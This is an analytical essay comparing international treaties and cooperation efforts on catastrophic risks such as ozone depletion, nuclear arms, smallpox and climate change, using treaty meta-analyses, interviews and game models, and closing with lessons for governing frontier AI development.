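Suppose a historian finds deep distrust between the parties in 16 of 20 failed negotiations and in eight of ten successful ones. The proportion is 80 per cent in both groups, so distrust doesn't help her predict which talks will fail, though it would have looked like the cause if she had examined only the failures. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other throughout the smallpox campaign and the negotiations for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and both efforts succeeded.

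Studying only the treaties that governments have signed can overstate how much treaties change what governments do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments may keep most of their treaty promises because they promise little more than they would have done anyway.

When several obstacles are present at once, removing one may change nothing, and an observer may wrongly conclude that it was never a problem.

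Leaders also misstate their reasons, as President Kennedy did about the missiles in Turkey. One way to check a stated objection is to see what happens after it is addressed. When the US Senate rejected the comprehensive nuclear test ban by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999, opponents argued that small tests might escape detection. The detection network has improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not voted again. Detection was therefore probably not the only obstacle. The senators may still have been sincere, since many also doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing. Private records are better evidence than speeches, but governments often keep them closed for decades, and AI companies may never have to open theirs.

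### What 224 studies of treaties found

The widest comparison is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties statistically. They could combine the results of 82 of these studies, which gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties, and judged only two of the 82 to be at serious risk of bias.

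The treaties dealt with the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs, security, or trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Some of the others may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and lose little by breaking them.

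Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion did better than treaties without them. Rules on complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties' effects also seemed to shrink as more countries joined the negotiations, perhaps because a larger group has to weaken the terms to reach consensus.

The finding about enforcement rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, researchers were therefore comparing two environmental treaties with 31 others, which differed from them in many ways besides enforcement. Governments may also accept penalties more readily when they already expect to comply. Poirier and Hoffman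 conclude that future treaties without enforcement, except on trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort, but two treaties are too few to support such a general rule.

Enforcement clauses cannot fully explain the success of trade treaties either, since 11 of the 20 had none. A likelier explanation is that a country can raise tariffs against one that breaks the treaty while still trading with the others. Countries that cut their emissions, by contrast, cannot exclude one that doesn't from the benefits of a stable climate.

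The definition of enforcement also matters. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the published plan for the analysis, lists "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. The Paris Agreement puts pressure on its members mainly through public comparison, so a reader using the plan's broad definition would expect more from the agreement than one who thought only of sanctions.

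Hoffman and colleagues put the results on a common scale by converting them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. An effect of 5 with a standard error of 1 scores 5, while an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10 scores 2. A high score can therefore reflect plentiful data as well as a large effect. Economists have decades of trade figures for most pairs of countries, which may explain part of trade treaties' advantage.

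Most of the agreements that matter for catastrophic risk are poorly suited to this method. The researchers included only treaties among more than two countries, which excluded New START and other agreements between the two largest nuclear powers. Nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented. The result for transparency also may not apply to arms control, because a government has little reason to retaliate when it learns that another country is mistreating children but a strong reason to respond when it learns that a rival is building missiles.

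### How much law covers each danger

Rhodes and Kemp surveyed international law on eight hazards, as well as inequality and ecological collapse, to see whether rules and institutions existed for each and where the gaps were. More law did not reliably mean better results. Climate change has some of the most extensive coverage, yet the Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels and has no procedure for responding quickly to an approaching tipping point. Asteroid defence seems to work well, although very little law covers it.

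Rhodes and Kemp credit the recovery of the ozone layer largely to the Montreal Protocol's enforcement and its limits on trade with non-members. This agrees with the treaty synthesis but isn't fully independent support for it, because the Montreal Protocol is among the best-known environmental treaties and researchers often study it.

Inattention may explain some gaps in cooperation better than free riding or distrust does. Super-volcanic eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years, far more often than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts, which occur about once every several hundred thousand. Yet no global organisation is responsible for volcanic risk, and countries have no common system of alert levels. Governments cannot prevent an eruption, which may explain some of the neglect, but they could prepare for failed harvests. No government would gain much by blocking such plans, so the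 obstacle may simply be that few officials think about them.

Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which countries would agree in advance to act much faster if scientists detected early signs of a catastrophe. Such a treaty would settle who must do what, but it would still depend on a precise warning. In experiments by Hurlstone, White and Newell, even a warning accurate to within 10 per cent did not reliably prevent disaster, though the players had no prior agreement on how to respond.

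The survey's AI section dates from 2019, when no international law directly governed the development of AI as capable as people. Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 count in which only 15 of 45 projects trying to build such systems were involved in safety research. Governments have since opened talks, but no treaty limits how capable a system may become.

### What policymakers say

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Most of those interviewed doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. They named these obstacles:

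- Officials have incentives to deal with this year's problems.
- Catastrophic risk gets little attention because it has no settled place on the agenda.
- Countries and companies compete economically.
- States compete for strategic advantage.

Unlike the obstacles in the game models, lack of attention might be overcome without anyone giving anything up. One interviewee compared legislators to "single parents with three jobs". Another had helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which led the government to spend a significant sum on research into the ethics of a catastrophic risk. Changing a few words would probably not have been enough to overcome a hostile lobby.

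A health security specialist told Nathan and Hyams that governments making a scarce product would have to serve their own citizens first, whatever they had agreed. Governments soon did so when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. The remark is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the specialist did not know how the vaccine campaign would turn out.

The interviewees identified no new obstacles at the level of individuals. This is weak evidence against personal conflict being an obstacle, since few officials would tell a researcher that they had blocked a policy out of dislike for a colleague. Nathan and Hyams found participants through trusted contacts and recommendations, and do not claim that their 16 participants represent policymakers in general. The interviews are much more useful for adding obstacles to the list than for ranking them.

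### Barrett's four dangers

Scott Barrett's 2016 paper, *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, compares climate change with the millennium bug, drug resistance and nuclear arms control. He argues that the chance of successful cooperation differs in each case, depending on whether the parties know the threshold at which the danger begins and what share of the benefit from its own effort each party keeps.

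The number of parties matters most when the threshold is uncertain. Suppose a unit of restraint costs a country 1 and reduces the expected damage to every country by *b*. If *b* is more than 1, each country will act even if the others don't. Free riding blocks a worthwhile effort when *b* is less than 1 but the total benefit to all the countries is more than 1. That range runs from 0.5 to 1 with two countries, and from about 0.005 to 1 with 190.

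Climate change combines an uncertain threshold with many parties, so Barrett's account predicts failure unless countries find some other way to make restraint pay.

The millennium bug was a fault in older programs that stored only the last two digits of the year and might fail at the start of 2000. Everyone knew the date, and each company or government would suffer most from its own failures. The account therefore predicts success, and few serious failures occurred. But countries that prepared much less than the United States also had few problems, so the danger may have been smaller than many people feared.

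Drug resistance grows a little each time somebody uses an antibiotic, with no clear point at which all the drugs stop working. Because other countries share the benefit of restraint, we would expect each country to do too little. We would still expect some action, because careful hospitals also protect their own patients. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters for farm animals in 2006 without waiting for a treaty. In 2024, governments at the United Nations set a goal of cutting deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10 per cent by 2030, but no country faces a penalty for missing it.

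Nobody knows exactly how many nuclear explosions would cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Barrett's argument therefore gives little reason to expect fear of that threshold to restrain states. But two countries own most of the weapons, and each can make its cuts depend on the other's. Global stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, though the end of the Cold War also made large arsenals less useful. Rhodes and Kemp judged that the cuts had not gone far enough to make a nuclear winter unlikely after an all-out war.

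Barrett's account fits all four dangers, but he already knew much of their record when he compared them. The laboratory experiments are a stronger test of his claim about thresholds, because he and Dannenberg made their predictions before the students played.

### Eleven cases side by side

The table below applies the same questions to eleven cases. Losses are those that restraint or sharing would impose.

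| Case | Known threshold | Ease of verification | Necessary parties | Concentration of losses | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes, no cases left | Easy | Every infected country | Low | None | Eradicated |
| Ozone layer | No | Fairly easy | A few large producers, then nearly all states | High, but producers could sell substitutes | Trade limits | Recovering |
| Millennium bug | Yes, a date | Mixed | Each owner of important computers | Low | Mainly commercial and legal pressure | Few serious failures |
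| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | No | Easy | Three states at first | High, but testing could continue underground | None | Members complied, others kept testing |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No | Hard | Laboratories in the field | High, but brief | None at first | Pause held |
| New START | No, only agreed limits | Fairly easy with inspectors | Two states | High, in the armed forces | Threat of retaliation | Lapsed in 2026 |
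| Biological weapons | No | Very hard | Every capable state | High, in secret programmes | Almost none | Soviet Union cheated |
| Climate change | Uncertain | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Large emitters | High, in fossil fuels | Weak | Warming continues |
| Drug resistance | No | Hard | Most states | Mixed | None | Slow progress |
| COVID-19 vaccine sharing | No | Easy | Producing and buying states | Voters waiting for doses | None | Late and unequal |
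| Silence on fission, 1939 | No | Easy, since papers are public | A few teams | High, for a team that was beaten | None | Failed |

No single factor separates the successes from the failures. Both cases with a known threshold succeeded, but so did several without one. The smallpox campaign succeeded even though it needed every infected country to cooperate, while the physicists of 1939 failed with only a few teams to persuade. Biologists paused their DNA experiments without formal enforcement.

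The most suggestive pattern is that, in the more successful cases, restraint placed little burden on most people, ended soon or left the losers with an alternative. Chemical companies could sell substitutes and weapons scientists could test underground, but a coal region has no comparable alternative ready. This supports Aklin and Mildenberger's emphasis on domestic losers as well as Barrett's on substitutes.

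Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how the treaties turned out, and that can influence the entries. In 1985, for example, the losses chemical companies faced from ozone controls would have looked much harder to overcome than they do now, because the American industry was still resisting controls. The cases are also not independent, because the designers of the climate treaties borrowed from the ozone treaties.

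Eleven cases are also too few to rule out coincidence. Suppose researchers scored each case as a success or a failure, then compared the results with 100 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each assigned to each case by coin toss. The chance that at least one feature would match the results, directly or in reverse, in ten or more cases is about 69 per cent. Five features allow 32 combinations even if each is only present or absent, so most combinations would have no case.

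Comparisons between more similar cases can help. The decision to leave underground tests out of the 1963 nuclear test ban is better evidence that verification mattered than any comparison between nuclear weapons and smallpox, though the governments also wanted to keep testing somewhere.

HFC refrigerants offer another close comparison because the Kyoto Protocol covered them as greenhouse gases before the 2016 Kigali Amendment added them to the Montreal Protocol. Rabe (2026) reports that Kigali kept the penalty of lost market access for countries that do not comply. Political support endured even as the likely industrial winners and losers changed, although the United States moved more slowly than Canada and Mexico. With full participation, warming by 2100 would be 0.4°C lower than if use of the gases continued. Both the treaty's design and the pollutant may therefore have mattered, though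 companies also had better substitutes by 2016.

### Which features carry over to AI

Governments built nuclear weapons in programmes they controlled, whereas private companies build the most capable AI models. A government that signed an AI treaty would also have to bind its own companies. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals made by private firms, shows that this is possible. But DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from those chemicals. An AI developer that has to hold back its best models may give up most of its expected growth.

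Rapid change is also harder to handle in AI than in nuclear arms control. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on strategic arms in November 1969 and signed their first agreements in May 1972. The agreements limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. If some measure of AI capability doubled every six months, it would grow 32-fold during talks of the same length. Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* describes a widening gap between how fast such risks develop and institutions' capacity to respond. The Montreal Protocol offers a model for a partial remedy, because its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty.

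Restraint is harder with AI because it means giving up large civilian benefits. Nuclear energy has civilian uses too, but power stations usually run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. AI has no similar threshold, since the same model may help both a hospital and a hacker. Limiting AI is therefore closer to limiting fossil fuels, although a limit on new frontier models would let people keep the benefits of existing ones.

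Like biological weapons research, progress in AI is hard to observe because work such as developing a better training method may leave no sign outside the laboratory. Large clusters of chips are easier to find, so how hard an agreement is to verify depends on what it limits. As with nuclear weapons, a small number of developers and countries lead in AI, at least until cheaper methods let others catch up.

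### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects. Mauricio Baker studied the record of nuclear inspection in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and concluded that, with enough preparation, governments could make the problems of checking large-scale AI development no harder than those they had managed with nuclear weapons. The preparation would include secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew a more cautious lesson from the Baruch Plan, which was that proposals for radical international control can win wide support, but some of that support may be tenuous or cynical.

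Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House disagree with the proposal for an AI agency in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), because nuclear inspectors can track a few physical materials, while AI is much harder to define and measure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), oppose policies that try to stop powerful AI from spreading. They think such policies would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies, so they prefer making society more resilient to misuse.

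The two sides are partly answering different questions. Baker's case is strongest for agreements about large clusters of chips, which inspectors can count, while Afina and Lewis's objection applies most to limits on software or on what a model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a separate problem, which is that even a perfectly verified limit could protect the companies that were already ahead.

Nuclear history supports Baker's advice to prepare early. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, eleven years before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which greatly expanded its inspections. Governments could similarly start testing ways to inspect AI chips before they agree on any limit, although they may have less than eleven years to practise.
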